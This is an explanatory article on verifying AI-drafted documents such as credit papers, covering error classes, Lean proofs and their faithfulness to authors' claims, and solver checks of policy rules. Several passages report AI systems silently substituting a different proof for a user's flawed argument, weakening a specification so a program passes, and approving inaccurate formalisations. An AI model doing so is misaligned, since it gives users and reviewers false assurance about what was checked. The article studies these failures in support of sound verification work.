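# Verifying AI outputs in high-stakes institutional work, by formal proof and by judgement

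## What there is to verify in an AI-drafted document

Large institutions make most decisions from written documents. A bank's committee approves a loan after reading a credit paper, and a minister settles a policy after reading a briefing. Neither has time to check the underlying files. Language models, AI systems that write text in response to instructions, now produce first drafts of such documents, so someone has to verify that each draft is a sound basis for a decision. A machine can do part of this work, in favourable cases with the certainty of a mathematical proof. The rest requires a person who knows the field and is willing to say that a sentence is misleading or a demand is excessive.

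Lending shows how far AI drafting has gone. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists what generative systems can do in commercial lending without scoring a borrower: copy figures from accounts into the bank's format, extract covenants (the promises a borrower makes in a loan agreement), research the industry and draft the credit memorandum. Banks often start using such tools without anyone deciding to. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) gives the example of a bank that buys software to copy figures, later finds it drafting memo language, and never updates its credit policy. In Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*, from October 2026, the bank's technology chief says that decisions on some smaller corporate loans now take minutes instead of weeks. If part of that time was spent on checking,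 the checking now has to happen faster or somewhere else.

A careless human draft often looks careless, but language models write fluently whether or not the facts support them, and published reports have already cited works that do not exist. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which examines AI-written explanations of credit scores, argues that fluency makes an ungrounded rationale more persuasive than the correct one.

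### Verification and specification

Verifying an output means checking whether it meets the standard its readers will rely on it to meet. Engineers use the word more narrowly. The *verification* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows the quality standard ISO 9000:2015 in defining it as objective evidence that something fulfils its specified requirements. NIST's *attribute validation* entry uses "validation" for evidence that a thing fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. A credit paper can contain every section in the bank's template and still be useless to the committee deciding on a particular loan. Its readers rely on it to meet both kinds of requirement, so a reviewer has to check both.

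A specification is a statement of what counts as correct, precise enough for a machine to apply. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), which sets requirements for the tasks used to test AI systems, offers a rough way to recognise one. Two experts each write a checking program from the statement. If the statement is well specified, anything that passes one program also passes the other.

Suppose a bank's policy reads "total debt must not exceed 4.0 times earnings", and two experts each write a program to check it. Lenders usually measure earnings by EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a rough gauge of the cash from which a company can repay debt. Depreciation and amortisation are accounting charges that spread the price of long-lived assets over their useful life. One expert might take EBITDA straight from the audited accounts, while the other might add back costs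 that the company does not expect to recur, which gives "adjusted" EBITDA. The same loan could then pass one program and fail the other, so the policy's wording is not yet precise enough to serve as a specification.

Bank supervisors have met the same ambiguity. The European Central Bank's draft guidance on leveraged lending (loans to companies with high debts) referred to unadjusted EBITDA. Market participants objected, and the final version permits adjustments if the bank can justify them (Shearman & Sterling, 2017). According to Mondaq, a function independent of the front office, the part of the bank that wins the business, must review the adjustments. Checking the EBITDA figure therefore requires judging whether the bank's justification is good enough, as well as checking the arithmetic.

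Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that something meets its specification. It is the strongest verification method, but NIST also lists inspection, analysis, demonstration and test. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) sorts verifiers by what supports the answer. Formal verifiers, such as proof assistants, are decisive, but only within a specified formal system. Empirical verifiers rely on observation, and the article includes software test suites here because tests never cover everything. Social-normative verifiers are institutional checks on decisions that affect people's rights or opportunities, such as credit decisions. Classifying credit this way seems right for deciding whether an institution should deploy an AI system, which is what concerns Konrad and colleagues, but it is too coarse for someone reviewing a single credit paper. A credit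 paper contains sums, quotations, predictions and advice, often in one paragraph, so the reviewer has to classify each claim separately.

### Claims with a mechanical test and claims that need judgement

A claim has a mechanical test of correctness when a fixed procedure, applied to agreed inputs, shows whether it is right, no matter who runs it. For example, "This loan would take transport to 4.9% of the loan book" can be checked by calculation. There is no such test for "These guarantees are reasonable", because two competent credit officers can agree on every fact about the borrower and still disagree about the guarantees, even if neither has made a mistake.

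A program can check some claims made in words, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in a contract, while some numerical results still need judgement. For example, the ECB describes leverage as high when total debt exceeds 6.0 times EBITDA, but Sidley (2017) reports that it also states this is not a bright-line test of a transaction's risk. Calculating the ratio is simple, but a reviewer must still judge what it means for a particular borrower.

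A check that a machine can run may also test the wrong thing. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including mathematics, law and humour, and compares three ways of predicting them: programs alone, programs plus written criteria applied by a language model, and a model trained directly on the texts and judgements. Some of the programs measured surface features such as length, which a machine can measure without error but which do not establish quality. On a mathematics forum, correctness checks were barely better than chance at predicting which answer the asker would accept, scoring at most 0.55 where chance is 0.5. Written criteria, such as whether the argument skips steps, scored 0.65 to 0.66. In every field, the trained model picked up something that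 both the programs and the written criteria missed.

None of those fields is lending, and the study measures what people preferred, which may differ from what was sound. Its percentages therefore do not carry over to credit papers. The middle category still applies, because much of a lending policy consists of criteria that a reviewer can put into words and a colleague can apply, although no program could.

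*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, concludes that what matters most is whether the specification is complete enough to check the result against, and that difficulty matters less. A compiler or test suite flags wrong answers that would otherwise give no warning. The review's examples of work without such a check include the factual accuracy of generated documentation.

Passing a set of tests gives little assurance if the tests check only part of the document. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) audited 25 software-work tasks and judged from the test code that in 13 of them a deliverable could alter content taken from its sources and still pass every public test. Running the tests confirmed this in two cases. Of those 13 tasks, 11 called for collections of records, while most of the fully checked tasks called for a single record or value. A credit paper,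 with its dozens of claims, resembles the tasks that called for collections. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, found a similar mismatch in its automatic graders. The presentation graders correctly gave zero to every empty or corrupt file, yet their scores were the furthest from human readers' scores, differing by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale. The spreadsheet graders sometimes gave credit to invalid files but still came within 3.8 points of the human scores.

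*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort in AI-assisted work and treats verifiability as a number between 0 and 1. It places standard reports near 0, since the AI writes them easily but a person must still review them. Even if verifiability were perfect, someone would still have to state what is wanted. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it for some tasks, such as recalling a fact, but not for others, such as solving a Sudoku. Having the source open helps a great deal, since the reviewer can look the fact up. But as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a check against sources covers only what the sources contain and doesn't test how the AI weighed them.

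### Five classes of error

A fact in an AI-drafted document can be wrong, meaning that the sources contradict it, or unsupported, meaning that they neither confirm nor contradict it. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the two. Four AI systems wrote 1,440 memos on 30 public companies, each from a fixed bundle of official filings, and the memos were split into 77,272 claims. A claim counted as refuted only if evidence for the same company, period and accounting basis directly contradicted it. Depending on the system, between 1.17% and 1.77% of claims were refuted, and human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 200 refuted labels they re-examined. Another 5% to 11% were checkable claims that the filings in the bundle could not settle.

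An unsupported claim may be true, but it can also do more damage than a wrong one. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found statements about events after the reporting period, and a memo's whole outlook might rest on such statements. Nothing in the filings contradicted them, so they tended not to be counted as refuted.

Low error rates per claim can also obscure how often a whole document contains an error. Between 37% and 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim. If each of *n* claims were wrong independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Luo and colleagues decline to predict from this formula because errors may cluster. In their data, Codex, OpenAI's agent, averaged 63 claims per memo, with 1.77% refuted. The formula predicts that about 68% of such memos would contain a refuted claim, but only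 37% did, because the errors were clustered, averaging three per affected memo.

An omission is a material point that the sources establish and the document leaves out. A point is material if it could change a reasonable reader's decision. Omissions differ from factual errors for a reviewer because they leave nothing on the page to look up, although *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) puts the two in one category, which is fair as a description of harm. One Codex memo on the retailer Home Depot described comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gives a rise of 0.8%. A reviewer can catch that error by searching the release. If the memo had not mentioned comparable sales at all, checking its claims would not have revealed the omission.

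A recommendation is disproportionate when the measure it proposes is too strong or too weak for its aim, given the burden it places on the people affected. A document can make a disproportionate recommendation even if all its facts are correct.

The last class is conflict with law, policy or risk appetite, meaning the kinds and amounts of risk that an institution has decided it is willing to take. A statement can cite a genuine source and still conflict with the law. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of AI answers on Canadian case law, categorised 25 statements that an AI grader had flagged as unsupported. Three presented non-binding material, such as a minority opinion, as binding law, and another three misapplied the law. Risk appetite covers more than limits, so a loan can stay within a limit and still be a kind the bank has said it wants fewer of. The ECB's consultation draft asked banks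 to define their appetite and strategy for leveraged lending, and asked senior management to review the limits at least once a year.

An error's visibility depends on more than its class. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors at three levels in 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese. Anyone can spot an impossible date, but spotting a misused technical term takes financial knowledge, and spotting a contradiction between distant passages requires reading the whole document. Human reviewers found about 61%, 45% and 44% of the errors at these levels, respectively. Over 80% of what they flagged was a real error, so they missed errors more often than they raised false alarms.

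### An invented credit paper

Suppose an AI drafts a credit paper recommending a £12m loan to a haulage company that already owes £6m. The company's EBITDA, calculated from its audited accounts, is £4.0m, but the draft adds back £0.8m of costs it labels "one-off" and uses "adjusted" earnings of £4.8m. The bank's policy caps total debt at 4.0 times earnings.

The multiple is familiar. According to Allen & Overy's *ECB warns banks that failure to comply with leveraged lending guidance*, the ECB calls a transaction leveraged when debt exceeds 4.0 times EBITDA. It excludes loans to small and medium-sized firms, though, and a real haulier of this size might well be one.

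Note 27 to the accounts discloses that a customer providing 38% of the company's revenue has given notice, but the draft omits this. The draft's proposed terms include monthly financial reporting and personal guarantees from all four directors, who would have to repay the debt themselves if the company could not. The loan would raise the transport sector's share of the bank's £6bn loan book from 4.7% to 4.9%, which is within the 5% limit, but the bank says in its risk appetite statement that it wants less low-margin transport lending.

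| Feature of the draft | Possible error | Check that could catch it | Mechanical or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of £4.8m, where the audited accounts give £4.0m | Wrong fact, or conflict with policy | Compare the figure with the accounts, then with the policy's definition of earnings | Mechanical, if the policy defines earnings |
| Total debt after the loan, under a cap of 4.0 times earnings | Conflict with policy | Write the cap as a logical rule and apply it to the figures | Mechanical, once the earnings figure is settled |
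| £0.8m of costs labelled "one-off" | Unsupported fact | Look for evidence in the accounts of this and earlier years | Source check, then judgement on whether the costs will recur |
| No mention of the customer's notice in note 27 | Omission | List the material points in the sources and look for each in the draft | Partly mechanical search; judgement on what is material |
| Guarantees from four directors, and monthly reporting | Disproportionate recommendation | Weigh the protection gained against the burden and the lighter alternatives | Judgement |
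| Transport rising from 4.7% to 4.9% of the loan book | Conflict with policy | Recalculate the share and compare it with the 5% limit | Mechanical |
| More transport lending, when the bank wants less of the low-margin kind | Conflict with risk appetite | Read the loan against the wording and purpose of the appetite statement | Judgement |

Some of these features may be sound. A bank can have good reason to want four guarantees, and some costs occur only once. The checks also depend on one another. The debt cap requires an earnings figure, the earnings figure depends on whether the £0.8m will recur, and deciding how much protection the bank should ask for requires knowing about the customer in note 27.

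## Proving a statement or a program correct

Few sentences in a credit paper look like theorems, but the programs that calculate its figures can come with a proof that they do so correctly. In mathematics, AI systems now write large numbers of formal proofs. These proofs have the same weakness whether they are about a theorem or a bank's software, because the machine checks a formal version of what somebody meant, and that version may mean something different.

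### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Most recent AI work uses Lean. Other proof assistants include Rocq and Isabelle.

To prove in Lean that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, someone first writes the claim as a formal statement, in which every symbol has an exact definition in Lean or its mathematics library, Mathlib. They have to choose whether the minus sign means subtraction on natural numbers, which stops at zero, so that 2 − 5 gives 0, or subtraction on integers, which gives −3. The choice doesn't affect the meaning here, because n³ is never smaller than n, but it could in another statement.

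The next step is to prove the claim, which can be done by induction. The claim holds for n = 0, because 6 divides 0. If it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1, because (n + 1)³ − (n + 1) equals (n³ − n) + 3n(n + 1). Either n or n + 1 is even, so 3n(n + 1) is a multiple of 6, and the sum of two multiples of 6 is also a multiple of 6.

Lean then expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the results it has already checked. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

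The kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. An AI can guess, misremember a theorem or try a hundred bad arguments without making the proof that finally passes any less reliable. *DafnyBench* (2024), a test of AI systems on software verification, likewise argues that when an AI writes programs, its own process needs no verification, since it can keep trying until its output verifies. Cook explains in *Automation and Validation* that a false result would get through only if the AI's proof were wrong in a way that happened to exploit an unknown bug in the checker. Cook thinks it far more likely that people will try to prove the wrong thing.

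A reviewer still has to look for gaps that Lean permits. An author can write the keyword `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes what needed proving. A single command lists the axioms behind a theorem. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, count a Lean result as a proof only if that list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms and the code contains no `sorry`.

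### Proving a program against its specification

A program's specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of its output. Suppose a bank wants a program that adds up its transport loans. The precondition is that every loan on the list has an amount and a sector. The postcondition is that the result equals the sum of the amounts of the loans whose sector is transport.

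The program goes through the list one loan at a time and keeps a running total. To prove it correct, its author supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout: after i loans, the running total equals the sum of the transport loans among the first i. The verifier has three things to establish:

1. The invariant is true at the start, when i is 0 and the total is 0.
2. If it is true after i loans, it is still true after i + 1.
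3. When the list ends, the invariant implies the postcondition.

Together these cover lists of every possible length, which no set of tests could do.

Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for Rust programs, turn what must be proved about a program into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. Solvers of this kind can also apply a bank's policy rules. In Lean, the author writes out more of the proof and the kernel checks it. Dafny's users write less of the proof but have to trust more software, since an error in the solver, or in the step that produces the formulas, could let an incorrect program pass.

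An AI can safely write the program, the invariants and the proof. Letting it write the specification as well is risky, because it can then pass verification by weakening the specification. Suppose the bank wants its loans ranked by size, but the postcondition requires only that the output be in descending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the loans in the input.

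Unrealistic preconditions cause the same trouble. Cook did some work for Amazon's drone programme and looked into collision-avoidance software that others had formally verified. The guarantee held if two objects flew at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude. Cook remarks that aircraft that flew so perfectly would not need the software. The example shows that a sound proof can give a buyer almost no information about safety in the air, though it is an anecdote, since he doesn't name the product.

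### What AI systems can prove now

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of AI-written proved code in 2025. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for generating verified code from a formal specification. The benchmark tested off-the-shelf language models on 12,504 specifications, and they succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates don't rank the languages fairly because the number of tasks differed between languages, although Dafny's solver probably helped by filling in steps that a Lean author must supply. On the narrower task of getting Dafny to verify a program, success rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved a good deal since then.

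A low success rate here differs from an error rate in an ordinary document, because when a model failed on a Lean task, it produced nothing that the checker accepted. The user lost time but did not receive a false assurance. Bursuc and colleagues also found that adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly improve performance. The models worked from the formal specification, so if it had been wrong, they would have proved the wrong program correct.

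Formal proof is now done on a much larger scale in mathematics. By early September 2026, Axiom Prover, the leading system on the Lean website's public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, had solved 264 of them. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results in fields such as coding theory and lattice cryptography. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used OpenAI's model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then put each argument into Lean. Finding all the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's customer prices, according to the same paper.

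In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the argument and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, called the problem "apparently" solved and wants the proof reviewed.

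On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It withdrew three the next day, so later accounts, such as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, give the total as 719. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Lean formalisations exist for about 42% of the main results, and OpenAI warns that some of the others could have problems.

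A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematics manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended, and OpenAI revised fourteen more. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

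Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He is concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof, and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. A Lean proof would not have shown whether they were relevant, because Lean's kernel does not test whether a result is new or worth knowing.

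Lean's kernel would reject a formal proof that a sign error had broken, but the same error could go unnoticed in the manuscript, because the manuscript and the formal proof can contain different arguments.

### The author's claim and its formal version

Eigner and colleagues distinguish three things in any machine check. The claim is what the author asserts, the artefact is what the tool runs, and the verdict is the tool's result. A validated tool connects the artefact to the verdict, so if Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The proof supports the author's claim only if the formal statement is a faithful translation of it, with the same meaning, and Lean does not check this.

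Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how easily the connection breaks. They begin with a true theorem: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. A user gives a chatbot, GPT-6 Astra, this proof:

> The roots are −1, twice, and 1, once. Hence p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is non-negative because both factors are.

The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square is never negative and x + 1 is non-negative for x ≥ −1.

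When the user asked the chatbot to write the argument as a Lean proof, it found the right factorisation, used that instead and produced code that Lean accepted. The theorem is true, so Lean's result was correct. But a user who took it as confirmation of the original argument would now believe a false factorisation and might use it again elsewhere.

This happens because AI systems typically write a formal proof using the author's text as a guide, submit it to Lean and revise it until Lean accepts it. The result counts as a success even if the AI repaired the author's mistake or replaced the argument altogether. In another example, the user's proof was correct, but the chatbot still returned a different one.

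OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper gave Bastounis and colleagues a harder case. One of its lemmas concerns N, which takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional surface. For a suitable function F, the lemma bounds N⁻¹F, the function whose derivative in that direction is F. If ‖F‖<sub>r</sub> stands for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches in size, the two versions are:

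- In the paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖<sub>m</sub> ≤ C ‖F‖<sub>m+4</sub>
- In Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖<sub>m</sub> ≤ K ‖F‖<sub>m+5</sub>

C and K are constants that depend on m. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input to control m derivatives of the output. The Lean version uses m + 5, so its result is weaker.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both break F into waves of different frequencies k, and undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor that grows with its frequency. In the paper, four extra derivatives leave terms that shrink like 1/|k|³, which have a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The Lean proof uses a general lemma with terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative.

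This mismatch may be harmless. F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and the extra derivative matters only if a later step depends on the exact number. Bastounis and colleagues also found that the Lean version of an estimate of the fluid's pressure has a different bound and a substantially different proof.

They accept that Lean certifies the theorem as formalised, and they do not say that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The argument that people will read is still unverified, and mathematicians will have to referee it like any other paper.

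Eigner and colleagues call an artefact statement-faithful if it establishes the same claim as the original, with the same objects, conditions and quantities, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. Statement-faithfulness is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true. A credit committee usually needs both, because it approves a loan partly on the reasons in the credit paper and may apply the same reasons to the next borrower.

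### Whether a machine can translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can always decide whether a certain kind of definition makes sense. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than every problem in a standard hierarchy of computational difficulty. If this applied to ordinary documents, a reviewer could never rely on an automatic translation.

In their example, a textbook author picks a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, x<sub>k</sub>) with integer coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x<sub>k</sub>. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N does. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, N does not exist, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0.

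Lean can still accept a translation of the remark. Mathlib's function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, but returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses it sets N to 0 and r to 1 without raising an error, and the algebraic steps remain valid. The same mistake can occur in a bank's program if it stores "months since last missed payment" as 0 for a borrower who has never missed one.

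Determining whether N exists can be extremely hard. A classic theorem shows that a given computer program halts on input n exactly when a certain polynomial equation, with nine unknowns besides n, has a solution. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide in every case whether a program halts, and deciding whether N exists is harder still. Even someone who could look up whether the program halts on any given input would have to check 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would never finish if it halted on all of them.

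The impossibility proof applies to a translator that must answer correctly for every polynomial in the family. It does not cover a translator that may reply "undecided", or one that only has to handle the definitions people actually write, few of which encode the behaviour of arbitrary computer programs. Deciding whether a program meets its specification is also impossible in general, yet models had reached 96% on Dafny verification by 2025.

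Applying this theorem to translation also depends on a convention. Bastounis and colleagues hold that the author's sentence has no faithful translation if N doesn't exist. But a translator could write the assumption into the formal statement as "there is a smallest such n, and for r = 1/(n + 1) the identity holds". A machine can produce that sentence for any polynomial without determining whether N exists. If N doesn't exist, the sentence is false and Lean would accept no proof of it, so the difficulty falls on whoever attempts the proof instead of the translator.

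Eigner and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a human has to stay involved. The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem is a poor reason for it, since people have no general method for deciding whether N exists either. A better reason is that whoever wrote an ambiguous sentence can say which meaning they intended.

The practical record is more worrying than the theorem. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2025) examines what was then the leading system for translating mathematical statements into Lean. Its published accuracy was 97%, as graded by language models, but a Lean expert put it at 67%. The paper also notes that researchers were still finding errors in April 2025 in miniF2F, a standard collection of formal problems from 2021, so people had missed wrong translations for years as well.

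Current models are much stronger than those of 2025, but a project from spring 2026 had similar trouble. Researchers at Meta reported translating 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues recount what members of the Lean community found when they examined the results. Meta's paper reported that 56% of one book's target statements had been formalised, but a reader who went through them concluded that none was accurate. Another reader found that the results the system had proved in the algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib. These forum comments show that AI checkers approved translations that specialists rejected, but they concern individual books and don't give an error rate for all 26.

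Specialists will not always be able to read everything. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can concentrate on its formal statement and the definitions it uses, because Lean's kernel checks the rest. To verify a written argument, a reader has to compare every step of it with the code.

### Auditing the translation

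Eigner and colleagues turn these failures into an audit procedure. First, before any tool runs, someone records the author's exact wording of the claim and its objects, conditions and conclusion, and notes whether the author's reasoning must also be preserved. After that, the AI may not change the claim without a person's approval. This stops it from proving something easier, adding a condition or repairing the author's argument without saying so.

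After the tools have run, a human or AI auditor works only from the frozen claim, the source and the final artefacts. The auditor does not see the notes of whoever built the artefacts, and so cannot simply adopt their reasoning. Some of the audit is mechanical, such as searching Lean code for `sorry`, added axioms and functions like `sInf` that supply default values.

The auditor then translates each artefact back into ordinary language, as literally as possible, and compares the result with the claim. In the polynomial example, the formal proof would translate back as "p(x) equals (x − 1)²(x + 1)", and anyone could see that the author had written something else. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch because the back-translation can be wrong. For example, an AI that misread the author's "odd" as "prime" when formalising the claim may still write "odd" when translating it back, which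 would hide the error.

The auditor also changes one condition or number at a time and reruns the check. If the polynomial proof still passed with "x ≥ −1" changed to "x ≥ −2", something would be badly wrong, because p(−2) = −9. A check that still passes after such a change has not used the condition, which is sometimes harmless. For example, the claim that 6 divides n³ − n remains true if "natural number" becomes "integer". The auditor therefore has to know which conditions ought to matter.

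The audit ends with a verdict on each claim, and there are five to choose from:

- **Faithful:** nothing in the audit turned up a mismatch with what the author wrote.
- **Proof changed:** the artefact establishes the author's claim but gets there by another route.
- **Statement changed:** the artefact establishes a different claim.
- **Undecided:** the auditor cannot settle whether the artefact matches the claim.
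- **Not proven:** a faithful attempt failed.

If several labels apply, "statement changed" takes priority, because readers would otherwise mistake the result for an answer to the author's question. The polynomial proof would count as "proof changed", and the Navier–Stokes lemma, taken by itself, as "statement changed".

When a sentence has more than one reasonable reading, the procedure calls for a person, because only the author can say which reading was intended. Eigner and colleagues ran their tools on the claim that the largest value of xe<sup>−x</sup>, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679. Their software detected that "0.37" could be exact or rounded and tested both readings. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic mathematics, refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the value 1/e but could not prove that it was the maximum.

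That run covered the tools but not the audit, and Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many mistranslations their procedure finds or how much human time it takes. In their setup, the same AI writes the formal version of a claim for every tool and translates each version back, so it can misread the claim in the same way each time. Agreement between the tools would not reveal this error. Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer.

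Credit papers have the same ambiguity whenever they round a ratio to one decimal place. Debt of 4.04 times earnings breaches a cap of 4.0, but it appears in the paper as 4.0, which is within the cap. The bank has to decide whether its policy applies to the exact or the rounded figure before anyone can write the rule for a machine.

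## Checking a document against rules written as logic

Once a bank has decided exactly what its debt cap means, a program can apply the cap to any credit paper. The usual tool is a solver, which works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. Before the solver can run, someone has to translate the policy and the sentence under review into logic. Language models can now do much of this translation, but the solver, like Lean's kernel, does not check whether the translation is accurate.

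### Variables, rules and three possible answers

A policy in logical form consists of variables and rules. The variables stand for the amounts and yes-or-no facts on which the policy depends, and each has a description in ordinary language. The rules connect them. The bank in the haulage example could define the variables `totalDebt`, `earnings` and `withinCap`, and write its cap as:

> withinCap ⇔ totalDebt ≤ 4.0 × earnings

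The double arrow means that the two sides are either both true or both false.

A sentence from the draft becomes a set of facts and a claim. "With debt of £18m and earnings of £4.8m, the company is within the cap" gives the facts totalDebt = 18 and earnings = 4.8, in millions of pounds, and the claim withinCap.

Statements are satisfiable if some choice of values for the variables makes all of them true. To check whether a claim follows from the rules and facts, the solver searches for a counterexample, a case in which they hold but the claim is false. It then does the same for the opposite claim.

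| Answer | Rules + facts + the claim's negation | Rules + facts + the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim follows | Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable |
| The claim contradicts the rules and facts | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
| The rules and facts leave the claim open | Satisfiable | Satisfiable |

If both tests come back unsatisfiable, the rules and facts already contradict each other. Any claim would then appear to follow, even a false one, so a checker has to rule out a contradiction before it reports that a claim follows.

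### The leverage rule applied to the haulier

The haulier would owe £18m after the loan, and the cap is four times earnings. With adjusted earnings of £4.8m, the cap allows £19.2m of debt. A counterexample would need 18 to be greater than 19.2, which is impossible, so the claim that the loan is within the cap follows from the rules and facts. With audited earnings of £4.0m, the cap allows only £16m, so the same claim contradicts the rules and facts.

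The solver's result is correct both times. Whoever supplied the earnings figure had already decided which definition of earnings the policy uses and whether it includes the £0.8m of "one-off" costs. A reviewer who sees only "passes the leverage check" would not know that the result depended on those decisions.

The reviewer learns more if earnings are left out of the facts. The solver can then neither prove nor disprove the claim, but it can return one case in which the loan passes and another in which it fails. The loan passes if earnings are at least £4.5m, which requires the bank to accept at least £0.5m of the £0.8m added back.

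The choice of variables can also create a contradiction. If the draft quotes both earnings figures and the translator stores both as `earnings`, that one variable would have to equal both 4.0 and 4.8. Separate variables for audited and adjusted earnings avoid this, but the rule must then use one of them.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a solver-based check for text written by language models. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a policy document, and the service extracts variables and rules from it. The service also scores how accurately the extracted policy represents the document and links each rule to the statements that support it. The customer then reviews and tests the policy. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the answer into the policy's variables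 so that the service can check it against the rules. The service reports its findings but doesn't block answers, so the customer must decide what to do with an answer that fails.

A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The claim might pass if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. Similarly, a bank's policy might have a variable for whether a director has signed a guarantee but none for whether the director could afford to pay.

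In announcing the product's general release, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but it names no data or study to support the figure. The closest published figure is in the paper behind the service, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), in which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues define soundness as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, which is a different measure from accuracy.

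In one of the paper's examples, the solver did better than two language models. A park charges $37.50 in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost $0.60 for each dollar they cover, but using them reduces the senior discount to 25%. A chatbot says that a senior with $35.40 cannot afford to visit. Without credits the visit costs $35.75, so the chatbot seems to be right, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged its answer valid. With $15 of credits, however, the visit costs about $35.34. The solver left the claim open and returned both cases. Anyone can buy credits, so a visitor would call the chatbot's answer wrong. A reviewer should therefore not treat "left open" as a mild result.

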